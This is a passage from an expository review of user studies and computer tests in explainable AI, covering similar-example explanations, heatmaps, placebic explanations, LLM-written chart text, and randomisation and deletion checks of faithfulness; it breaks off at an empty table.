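The similar photographs helped people reject wrong labels mainly when the network had low confidence. People who saw them rejected 88.60 per cent of these labels, compared with 78.64 per cent for people who saw only the confidence. In one case, the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, and the similar photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the input lacked. When the network was wrong but had high confidence, the photographs hardly helped (44.76 against 43.16 per cent),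 probably because the input resembled the wrong class.

Similar photographs also helped people accept correct labels when the network had little confidence in them (83.93 against 75.51 per cent). For example, close-up photographs of African hunting dogs helped people recognise one that was partly hidden.

At medium confidence, people shown similar photographs were slightly worse at rejecting wrong labels. But about 63 per cent of the medium-confidence photographs they misjudged had debatable official labels, so some of their answers may have been right.

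### Why the same examples failed with dogs

For dog images, the similar photographs raised the share of correct labels that people accepted from 75.14 to 79.56 per cent, but lowered the share of wrong labels they rejected from 41.71 to 33.01 per cent. D therefore fell from about 17 to 13 points. Across all the dog images, including the adversarial ones, people who saw similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation maps were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the confidence. No group reached 66.7 per cent accuracy, which someone could get by rejecting every label.

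The wrong label was often a breed that looks almost the same as the right one, such as a Gordon setter for a mountain dog, so three photographs of Gordon setters looked like good evidence for the label. Heatmaps did not help either, because they tended to mark a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that separates the breeds.

People shown similar photographs did no better on dog breeds they said they knew (56.35 per cent) than on other breeds (57.75 per cent), although Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results to lay people's limited knowledge of dogs. Knowing what a Gordon setter looks like may not be enough to tell it from a similar dog.

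On adversarial dog images, people did best with the confidence alone. The published averages imply that they rejected about 68 per cent of these images' labels, compared with about 65 per cent for people with Grad-CAM and 58 per cent for people with similar photographs. (The same calculation gives 75.06 per cent for similar photographs on adversarial ImageNet images, where the published figure is 75.07.)

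Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-confidence images among both the right and the wrong labels, so the confidence scores gave almost no indication of which labels were right. The result therefore does not show that confidence scores are a good guide. People who saw only the scores must have relied mainly on their own judgment. The explanations made people more willing to accept labels they would otherwise have doubted.

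In ordinary use, most labels are right and the network is usually more confident when it is right. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how well people would do under these conditions by reweighting the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs. With ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence would judge 84.79 per cent of labels correctly. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would be correct for 80.79 per cent.

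For dogs, reweighting changes which explanation looks best. People shown similar photographs would judge 82.88 per cent of labels correctly, more than any other group and slightly more than the confidence rule (81.14 per cent). This is mainly because about 71 per cent of ordinary dog photographs have a correct label and high confidence. People shown similar photographs accepted 97.46 per cent of these labels, compared with 86.67 per cent for people who saw only the confidence, which adds nearly eight percentage points to overall accuracy. But they were still worse at rejecting wrong labels.

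### Machine-learning researchers and automatic scores

Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.67 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.00 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues call similar photographs significantly more useful to these experts, but with so few people, the 8.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. The experts were no more accurate than lay people who saw the same explanations, so there is no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works helped them use it.

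Developers often score heatmaps automatically, for example by checking whether the brightest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often people correctly judged each photograph's label. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For the other combinations of heatmap method and image collection, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

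Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very noisy and the true correlations may be stronger. The comparison also covered only correctly labelled photographs, so it can't show whether a map with a better score helps people notice an error. There is still good reason to expect a weak link, because a map scores well by marking the object, and it may do that even when the network gives the object the wrong name.

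### Judging a prediction from its explanation alone

Nguyen and colleagues' participants could reject a label without looking at the explanation if they recognised the object. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) prevented this by hiding the names of the predicted classes. It reported 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, some using photographs of birds from 200 species and others using ImageNet.

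The study tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up the evidence for a class from small regions of the image and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs. ProtoTree also uses patches, but arranges them in a decision tree that checks whether each one is present.

In the first task, people saw an explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was right, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

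| Images and explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | D (points) | Four-way choice, model right | Four-way choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% | – |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% | – |
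| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 | 38.4% | 26.0% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. But their study had no group without explanations, because people in it would have had nothing to base an answer on, and some participants may answer "right" when they are unsure. Judging by the values of D, which are more informative, ProtoPNet and BagNet gave people some help with birds, while ProtoTree gave them almost none.

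Kim and colleagues summarise accuracy on the four-way choice as only 40 per cent. This is roughly the average of the last two columns, whose values range from 26.0 to 71.2 per cent. People did much better when the model was right, but in practice they would not know whether it was.

Grad-CAM on birds gave both the highest score on the four-way choice and one of the lowest values of D. This may be because people could compare four heatmaps side by side in the four-way choice but had nothing to compare with in the task that measured D. A doctor who sees a single heatmap also has nothing to compare it with.

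Participants in the Grad-CAM study also tried to pick the class the model had predicted. When the model was wrong about a bird, they identified the predicted species 53.6 per cent of the time but the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time. The heatmaps apparently gave them some idea of what the model had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was right. They would have needed to know which markings distinguish the species to judge that.

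### When people and models disagree about similarity

Prototype explanations depend on people seeing the resemblance that the model found. For ProtoTree, participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but neither was significant, and their p-values imply that each was based on only about ten data points, which is too few to show much. The ProtoTree result is more worrying. If a patch looks unlike the bird, a person may reject a correct prediction. If it looks similar for reasons the model didn't use, they may misunderstand why the model chose that species.

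ProtoTree's low scores don't seem to be due to confusion about how decision trees work, since participants answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple tree correctly. Kim and colleagues had also simplified ProtoTree's explanations so that participants worked through only the last two steps, because people in pilot studies found the full explanations overwhelming.

Across the studies, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

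Kim and colleagues then asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the model with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. Taken literally, the last figure means they would accept about 11 more mistakes per 100 scenes in exchange for explanations.

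These explanations had done little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, so this would usually be a bad trade. But their answers had no consequences, and some people may want explanations for other reasons, such as finding out what went wrong after an accident.

### Heatmaps that make people trusting or sceptical

An explanation can help people notice errors, or it can just make them more suspicious of every prediction. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. Its 139 participants saw photographs with the true label and an explanation, but without the network's prediction, and judged whether the network had been right. Half of the predictions were wrong. Five of the six types of explanation were heatmaps, and the other showed the network's confidence in its top three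 choices.

| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 35.6% | 39.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 20.5 |
| LRP | 74.8% | 58.3% | 16.5 |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 11.6 |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 9.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 6.5 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP was by far the best at helping people question the network's decisions, because people who saw it identified 78.1 per cent of the wrong predictions. But these people also judged two-thirds of the right predictions to be wrong. SHAP made them sceptical in general, which does little to help someone who needs to know which predictions to question. People who saw Grad-CAM or LRP accepted most of the right predictions and most of the wrong ones.

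These tendencies may come from how the maps look. A compact patch over the main object suggests that the network has recognised it, while scattered dots suggest confusion. Neither impression is reliable, because a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another may still respond mainly to the dog.

The confidence scores had the highest D by a wide margin. This does not conflict with the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who deliberately matched the confidence of right and wrong labels. Labarta and colleagues apparently did not, so a high score remained a sign that the network was probably right. Confidence is also easier to read than a heatmap, but it can't help with confident errors and doesn't show what caused an error.

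The scoring can also penalise a good explanation. Labarta and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognised a horse because of a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A heatmap that marks the tag shows that the classifier is unreliable, so a person might reasonably guess that the prediction was wrong. That guess would count as a mistake in the study because the prediction was right. Decision tasks in general have this weakness because they measure whether people accept right answers, not whether they notice bad reasons for them.

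### The same explanations in two different tasks

A prediction test can give a different result from a decision task even when the explanations are nearly identical. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and the output of a simulated AI that assessed whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about six of the meals. For half of the photographs, participants saw examples of four meals that the AI had classed as similar, and for the other half they saw a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. The list is a kind of rule-based explanation because people must reason from known facts about ingredients to a conclusion about the meal.

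In one experiment, 183 people were told a meal's true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own decision about the meal. People trusted and preferred the examples in the first experiment but the ingredient lists in the second, even though those in the second experiment recognised the AI's errors better when they saw examples.

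A developer who relied on ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing errors. With ratings from the prediction task, the developer would have chosen the one that exposed errors better, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences changed because the two tasks require different kinds of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but they can glance at it or ignore it when they are thinking about a meal. A short list of ingredients is probably quicker to take in than four photographs. People may like it for this reason and still not check it carefully.

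In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar meals it displayed as examples made the error visible. But the researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the examples reflected the error better than those found by searching the training data might.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a study in which people talked through their reasoning, but they warn that this may make people think harder than they normally would. Requiring people to form their own opinion before they see the system's recommendation could have a similar effect in practice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to do this.

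### Similar houses with counterfactual steps

Examples are harder to use when they differ from the new case in several ways at once. To deal with this, estate agents take the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to make these adjustments. Their program starts with a real house and changes it into the house being valued, usually one feature at a time. Each change is a small counterfactual that shows how the model's valuation responds.

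In one example, a similar house had sold for $600,000:

1. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800.
2. Improving its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800.
3. Moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800.

The adjusted price is about $570,700. A second house has an adjusted price of $662,300. The program averages the two, giving more weight to the more similar house, and gets $620,200.

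The third step looks suspicious because hardly any buyer would pay $44,800 to live about 80 metres closer to the centre. An ordinary example would not reveal this. A user who reads the steps could notice the model's odd response to distance and trust the valuation less.

Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries by giving a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. People who saw the step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors than people who saw unadjusted examples, examples with a simple linear formula, or examples adjusted in one linear step. Their ranges were also narrower. Two examples worked better than one, but errors rose again when people saw four instead of three.

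Nobody accepted or rejected a prediction, so this did not test appropriate reliance. In a separate computer test, the step-by-step method also produced the most accurate estimates, so people could have done better just by copying the number on the screen. That number can differ considerably from the model's own prediction because the program starts from real sale prices. For the house above, the model predicted only $504,600.

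People's ratings hardly reflected the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that participants found their method more helpful, but the p-value of 0.041 is above the 0.005 threshold they had chosen for the study. Ease-of-use ratings did not differ. In an earlier study with 25 students, some participants found the full table of steps overwhelming. Property professionals liked seeing one change at a time, but one pointed out that the houses in the intermediate steps are imaginary and have no real market price.

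### When an example exposes an error

The examples helped people reject a wrong prediction when they could see a relevant difference, such as the colours of a lorikeet or the sauce beside the churros. They did harm when the wrong class looked almost the same as the right one. In the experiments with handwritten digits described earlier, similar training cases likewise made the network's mistakes seem more reasonable.

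The way a program selects examples can make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues took all three photographs from the predicted class, so a person judging a mountain dog labelled as a Gordon setter saw three setters and no mountain dogs. Hou and Wang's program similarly showed clinicians only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. Adding the most similar cases from the model's second choice would let people compare the two classes, although a lay person might still be unable to tell the two breeds apart.

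Examples can also show how reliable the model has been on similar cases. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw the real price of each similar house and the AI's prediction for it. In the example above, the AI had undervalued one house by 7.6 per cent and the other by 11.3 per cent, which suggests its prediction for the new house was also too low. One student reasoned this way and raised an estimate above the AI's prediction. Another found it hard to draw any conclusion when the AI had overvalued some houses and undervalued others.

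People can use examples this way without recognising a subtle visual difference or knowing why the model made its prediction. A radiologist who could not see what was wrong with a classifier's diagnosis might still reject it after learning that the classifier had misclassified the three most similar scans.

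## Experiments with empty, random or embellished explanations

To interpret a rating, researchers need a control that contains no information about the classifier, like the object map in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Suppose a bank tells one group of refused applicants how much lower their debt had to be for them to get the loan, and tells another group that it refused them because its algorithm found their applications unsuitable. The second explanation contains nothing the applicants didn't already know. If both groups rate their explanation 5 out of 7, the rating does not measure what the explanation contains, and people may just be pleased that the bank gave a reason.

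With a third group that gets no explanation, a researcher can split the effect of a real explanation on the average rating R into two parts:

$$R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{none}} = (R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{empty}}) + (R_{\text{empty}} - R_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the explanation's content, and the second is the effect of getting any explanation at all. A study that compares a real explanation only with no explanation measures the sum of the two.

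### A diet app with empty reasons

Researchers call explanations without information "placebic", after the placebo pills in drug trials. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, who asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let one of the researchers go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher mentioned being in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the researcher's reason was having to make copies, which told them nothing new.

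Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations with a mock-up diet app that gave fixed recommendations. Thirty people with IT backgrounds, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. In the version with the empty explanation, the app asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanation added that the algorithm used them to work out how many calories and nutrients the mother needed.

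Participants rated the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" from 1 to 5. The average ratings, calculated from the published answer counts, were 2.9 without explanations, 4.2 with empty ones and 4.6 with real ones. By the equation above, the explanations' content accounts for 0.4 of the 1.7-point difference, and getting any explanation accounts for the other 1.3. These figures are very rough because each group had ten people, and Eiband and colleagues did not test them for significance.

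For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The empty explanation also promised the best result from the recommended meal. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the empty reason did.

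Eiband and colleagues suggested that other researchers use an empty explanation as a baseline. Ooge, Kato and Verbert did so in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* and got a different result. They studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended mathematics exercises. The empty explanation was that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The real one gave a prediction of how many attempts the pupil would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed.

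After five exercises, pupils who had seen real explanations reported significantly more trust than pupils who had seen empty explanations or none. The latter two groups did not differ significantly, and the group with empty explanations gave the website the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. However, the trust score included a rating of the website's transparency, which real explanations would naturally raise. When Ooge and colleagues asked directly about trust in the recommendations, they found no significant difference. With 12 or 13 pupils per group, their study could also have missed a moderate effect of the empty explanations.

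### Pension advice that restates the answer

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report a much larger experiment that tested participants' understanding as well as collecting their ratings. They asked 189 people in the United States to decide when imaginary people should start drawing their Social Security pension. Those who start later, up to the age of 70, get larger monthly payments but for fewer years. Participants saw each imaginary person's expected lifespan, marital status and basic pension, and tried to choose the age that would give the highest total payout.

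After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age to file according to an online pension calculator. One group of 63 people saw only this age. The other two groups also saw an explanation that the researchers had written and attributed to an "AI agent". For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The other explanation, which Shymanski and colleagues call actionable, was that the person would live a long time and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Participants could apply this reasoning to the next case.

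Ten new cases followed without explanations. The table shows how many years participants' choices were from the best age, on average.

| | No explanation | Empty | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). Compared with people who had no explanations, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). People who had read empty explanations did no better than people who had none.

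Shymanski and colleagues write in their abstract that participants found the empty and actionable explanations equally satisfying. Judging from the published statistics, satisfaction with the agent differed by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point or more (p = 0.048). But only one of the three statements behind this score mentioned the explanations, while the other two were about whether participants enjoyed the agent or working with it.

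Participants also rated three statements closer to perceived understanding, such as whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases better. On these, actionable explanations scored about 0.44 points higher than empty ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the scores did not pass the test for equivalence either. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.35, compared with a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in test errors. Ratings of perceived understanding may therefore have reflected half of the difference in actual understanding or none of it.

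The study is good evidence that people can enjoy an explanation without learning from it, but weaker evidence that they can't tell whether they have learned. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on subjective measures without objective ones. This advice is sound either way, because the test clearly distinguished the two explanations and the questionnaires, given to the same participants, did not.

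They also found that people who made smaller errors in the test rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). They think doing well leads people to rate an explanation highly, whatever its quality. That is plausible, since participants had just seen their errors and bonuses. But people who had learned more from an explanation would also make smaller errors and rate it higher, so the correlation can't show whether doing well caused the higher ratings.

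### Heatmaps from the wrong model and from no model

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested worthless heatmaps. They asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw the guess of a neural network, which was always the same network, and some saw one of three heatmaps:

- a strong map, made with Integrated Gradients from the network that had made the guess, which mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face;
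- a spurious map, from a second network trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age, which often marked the background as well as the face;
- a random map, with blobs placed near the edge of the picture by a program that used no network.

Only the first describes the network whose guess participants saw. At the end, participants answered a single question, on a seven-point scale, about how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed.

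| Shown to participants | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's guess made people more accurate, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. People did as well with a cartoon robot called Pat, who "isn't perfect", and no map as they did with the strong map.

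The random map scored only 0.66 points lower than the strong one on a scale from 1 to 7, or 11 per cent of the range. A developer who tested only the random map would have seen an average rating of 4.71, above the midpoint of 4, and might have concluded that people found it reasonable. Developers could make this mistake because some saliency methods produce maps that hardly change when the network's weights are randomized.

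Still, participants rated the three maps in the right order. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of about 83 people would be 0.46 points. The gap between strong and random maps is therefore probably real, but the gap between strong and spurious maps may not be. This suggests that the order of ratings is more informative than their level. Small differences between explanations can be meaningful, but a high rating alone does not show that an explanation contains anything.

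Participants probably rated the random maps lower because the blobs missed the face. One participant noticed that the model "was picking inaccurate locations". But participants could not tell whether a map came from the right network, and they might have rated the random blobs as highly as the strong map if the blobs had landed on people's eyes. The question also combined ease of understanding with reasonableness. A blob in the corner is easy to see, so a person could give it a fairly high rating without finding it reasonable.

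Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' age guesses were to the network's, which is a form of reliance. People who saw random maps guessed about half a year further from the network than people who saw no map. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further away, so the study doesn't rule out a substantial loss of trust.

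Participants may also have been sensible to ignore a bad map. One wrote that the network was poor at recognising faces but that its age estimates sounded mostly right. This was a fair assessment of what the participant had seen, and it led to the right decision in this experiment because the good network had made all the guesses. But if the map had been faithful, the network's reliance on the wall would have been a serious concern.

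Other evidence shows that a strange explanation can reduce confidence in a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy on the cases they saw when its explanations made less sense to them. So people do respond to an explanation's content, specifically to how plausible it seems. If an accurate network recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a heatmap that faithfully shows this could lower confidence in the same way.

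### Text added to an explanation chart

An explanation can also become more convincing even when the information from the model stays the same. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) collected seven explanations from published research, including a SHAP chart, a LIME chart and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also read images, write an explanation of each one. The text described what the model being explained did, how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and why that was useful.

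The 128 participants saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with the text, in either order. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood how the model worked and how much they trusted its prediction. With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, with gains of 0.19 to 0.53 points for individual charts. Stated trust rose less, from 3.76 to 4.01. The predictions and charts were the same both times, so the increase in trust came from the text.

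The increase in understanding is more certain than the increase in trust. People who see a chart both with and without text may guess what the researchers expect. To avoid this, Truss and colleagues also compared only each person's first set of ratings, when half the participants had seen the charts alone and half had seen them with text. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32).

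Some of the texts also contained claims about performance. The circuit board text cited an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone read the heatmap. These claims can't explain the whole effect, because the gains were only slightly smaller when the two charts whose texts contained favourable claims were excluded.

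Truss and colleagues did not test whether the text helped people read the charts better. They acknowledge that their results are consistent with the text giving people either a real understanding or an illusion of one.

The time people spent on each page gives some reason to suspect an illusion. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, which would take roughly 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The median time on that page, including the time spent giving ratings, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. Most participants therefore can't have read the whole text, yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding. People whose perceived understanding rose more tended to spend slightly less extra time on the pages with text (r = −0.18).

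But people may not need to read the whole text. The two sentences on how to read the heatmap take about eight seconds to read, and one of them gives the meaning of the colours. In an earlier run with 63 other people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, adding the text nearly doubled the median time per page, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. The gains were similar (0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust), so perceived understanding rose by about the same amount whether or not people spent long enough to read much of the text.

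### Separating help from persuasion

There is good reason to think that added text improves understanding. A SHAP chart for a whole dataset can use position, colour and density at once, and someone who has never seen one needs to know what each means. The two charts that people understood least on their own, this kind of SHAP chart and the circuit-board heatmap, also had the largest gains from the text. Better understanding would explain this pattern, but so might persuasion, because low ratings have more room to rise.

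Good text could even lower perceived understanding. Xuan and colleagues found that people infer too much from charts of feature importance. The circuit-board text includes a warning that the heatmap shows where the model found an anomaly but not why it occurred. A person who understands this warning might feel less sure of understanding the model but make fewer mistakes about it.

Empty explanations may also be less likely to satisfy experts. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, and limit their own conclusions to people without such expertise. The IT backgrounds of the people who used the diet app don't contradict this, because knowing about computers doesn't tell anyone how a particular app plans meals. A dietitian, for example, might have objected to an explanation that mentioned no nutrients.

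But experts can also reject a faithful explanation. The clinicians in Hou and Wang's study may have done so when they complained about highlighted words such as "of". Expertise helps people notice that an explanation is medically empty or odd, which is different from knowing whether it accurately describes the model.

To separate help from persuasion, researchers could give four groups the same chart with different text, then ask them to rate their understanding and read a new chart of the same kind without any text. Using a new chart matters because participants could otherwise repeat answers from the text. The two possibilities predict different results:

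| Text beside the first chart | If people learn from the words | If the words only persuade |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Empty, with the same length and tone | Score unchanged | Rating higher, score unchanged |
| Accurate | Rating and score higher | Rating higher, score unchanged |
| Fluent but wrong, for example with the colours reversed | Score lower | Rating higher, score unchanged |

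Accurate text might improve people's reading of the chart and also make them trust the model more than they should. To check, the researchers could add a decision task and see whether the text increases D or only reliance.

Responses to the statements about helpfulness in the pension study suggest that accurate text might raise ratings by 0.3 standard deviations more than empty text. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need about 175 people in each group, compared with 63 in that study.

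## Computer tests of faithfulness and the limits of human ratings

Testing whether people have learned to read a chart does not show whether the chart describes the model correctly. To check that, researchers change the model or the input by computer and see whether the explanation fits the result. Such checks matter because explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

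### Randomising the network behind a heatmap

If a heatmap looks the same after a network has lost everything it learned, the heatmap can't be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
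3. Continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the two sets of heatmaps look alike, they don't show what separates a 3 from a 7.

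Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to pick out a cat's stripes, also failed, because guided backpropagation supplies its fine detail.

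Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores almost at once, but the maps still looked much like the originals, and a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background stays visible.

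Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted beside the label "junco" can easily take it as evidence that the network used the bird to classify the image.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can pass this test by being useless. Two maps of pure random noise have nothing in common, so a program that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, one of the similarity measures in the original test. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

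$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and C is a constant. For unrelated patches the covariance is zero, which leaves a small number, and the test counts low similarity as success. Raw gradient maps are noisy, and this may be part of the reason they did so well.

A faithful method can also do badly on a randomisation test. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, its class scores remained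 clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also stay similar.

The test's results also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, with one network trained to name the first object and another trained to name the second. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, producing maps that highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation maps therefore depend at least partly on the model. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, the maps from trained and untrained networks may both outline that object, which makes the method look worse than it is.

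Binder and colleagues also ranked the methods by blurring the highest-scored regions of an image and recording how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. Binder helped invent LRP, so he is not a neutral judge. The blurring test may also favour outlines, because blurring an object's edges probably harms most classifiers, whichever features they rely on. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to rank methods by randomisation alone.

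No one in this dispute defends explanations that don't depend on the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing the test the bare minimum for an explanation method, and recent papers mostly treat the test that way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges the objections to it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for reporting on explanation features, pairs it with a "white box check", in which the method has to explain a simple model whose reasoning is already known.

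Some of the old problems remain. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random instead of working down from the top. It scores a method as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation, so a program that produced pure noise would score close to 1, the best possible result.

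### Deleting parts of the input

Deletion tests keep the model as it is and remove the features that an explanation marks as important. Two common measures for text compare the model's score s for the full input x with its score for part of it. With R as the set of highlighted words,

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

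If an explanation is faithful, the highlighted words alone should nearly reproduce the model's score (low sufficiency), and removing them should make the score fall (high comprehensiveness). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Suppose a model scores film reviews by giving 2 points if a review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 1 point if it contains "funny". It then converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. A review with all three words gets 3 points, which gives a probability of 0.95. One explanation highlights "great" and another highlights "funny".

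| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
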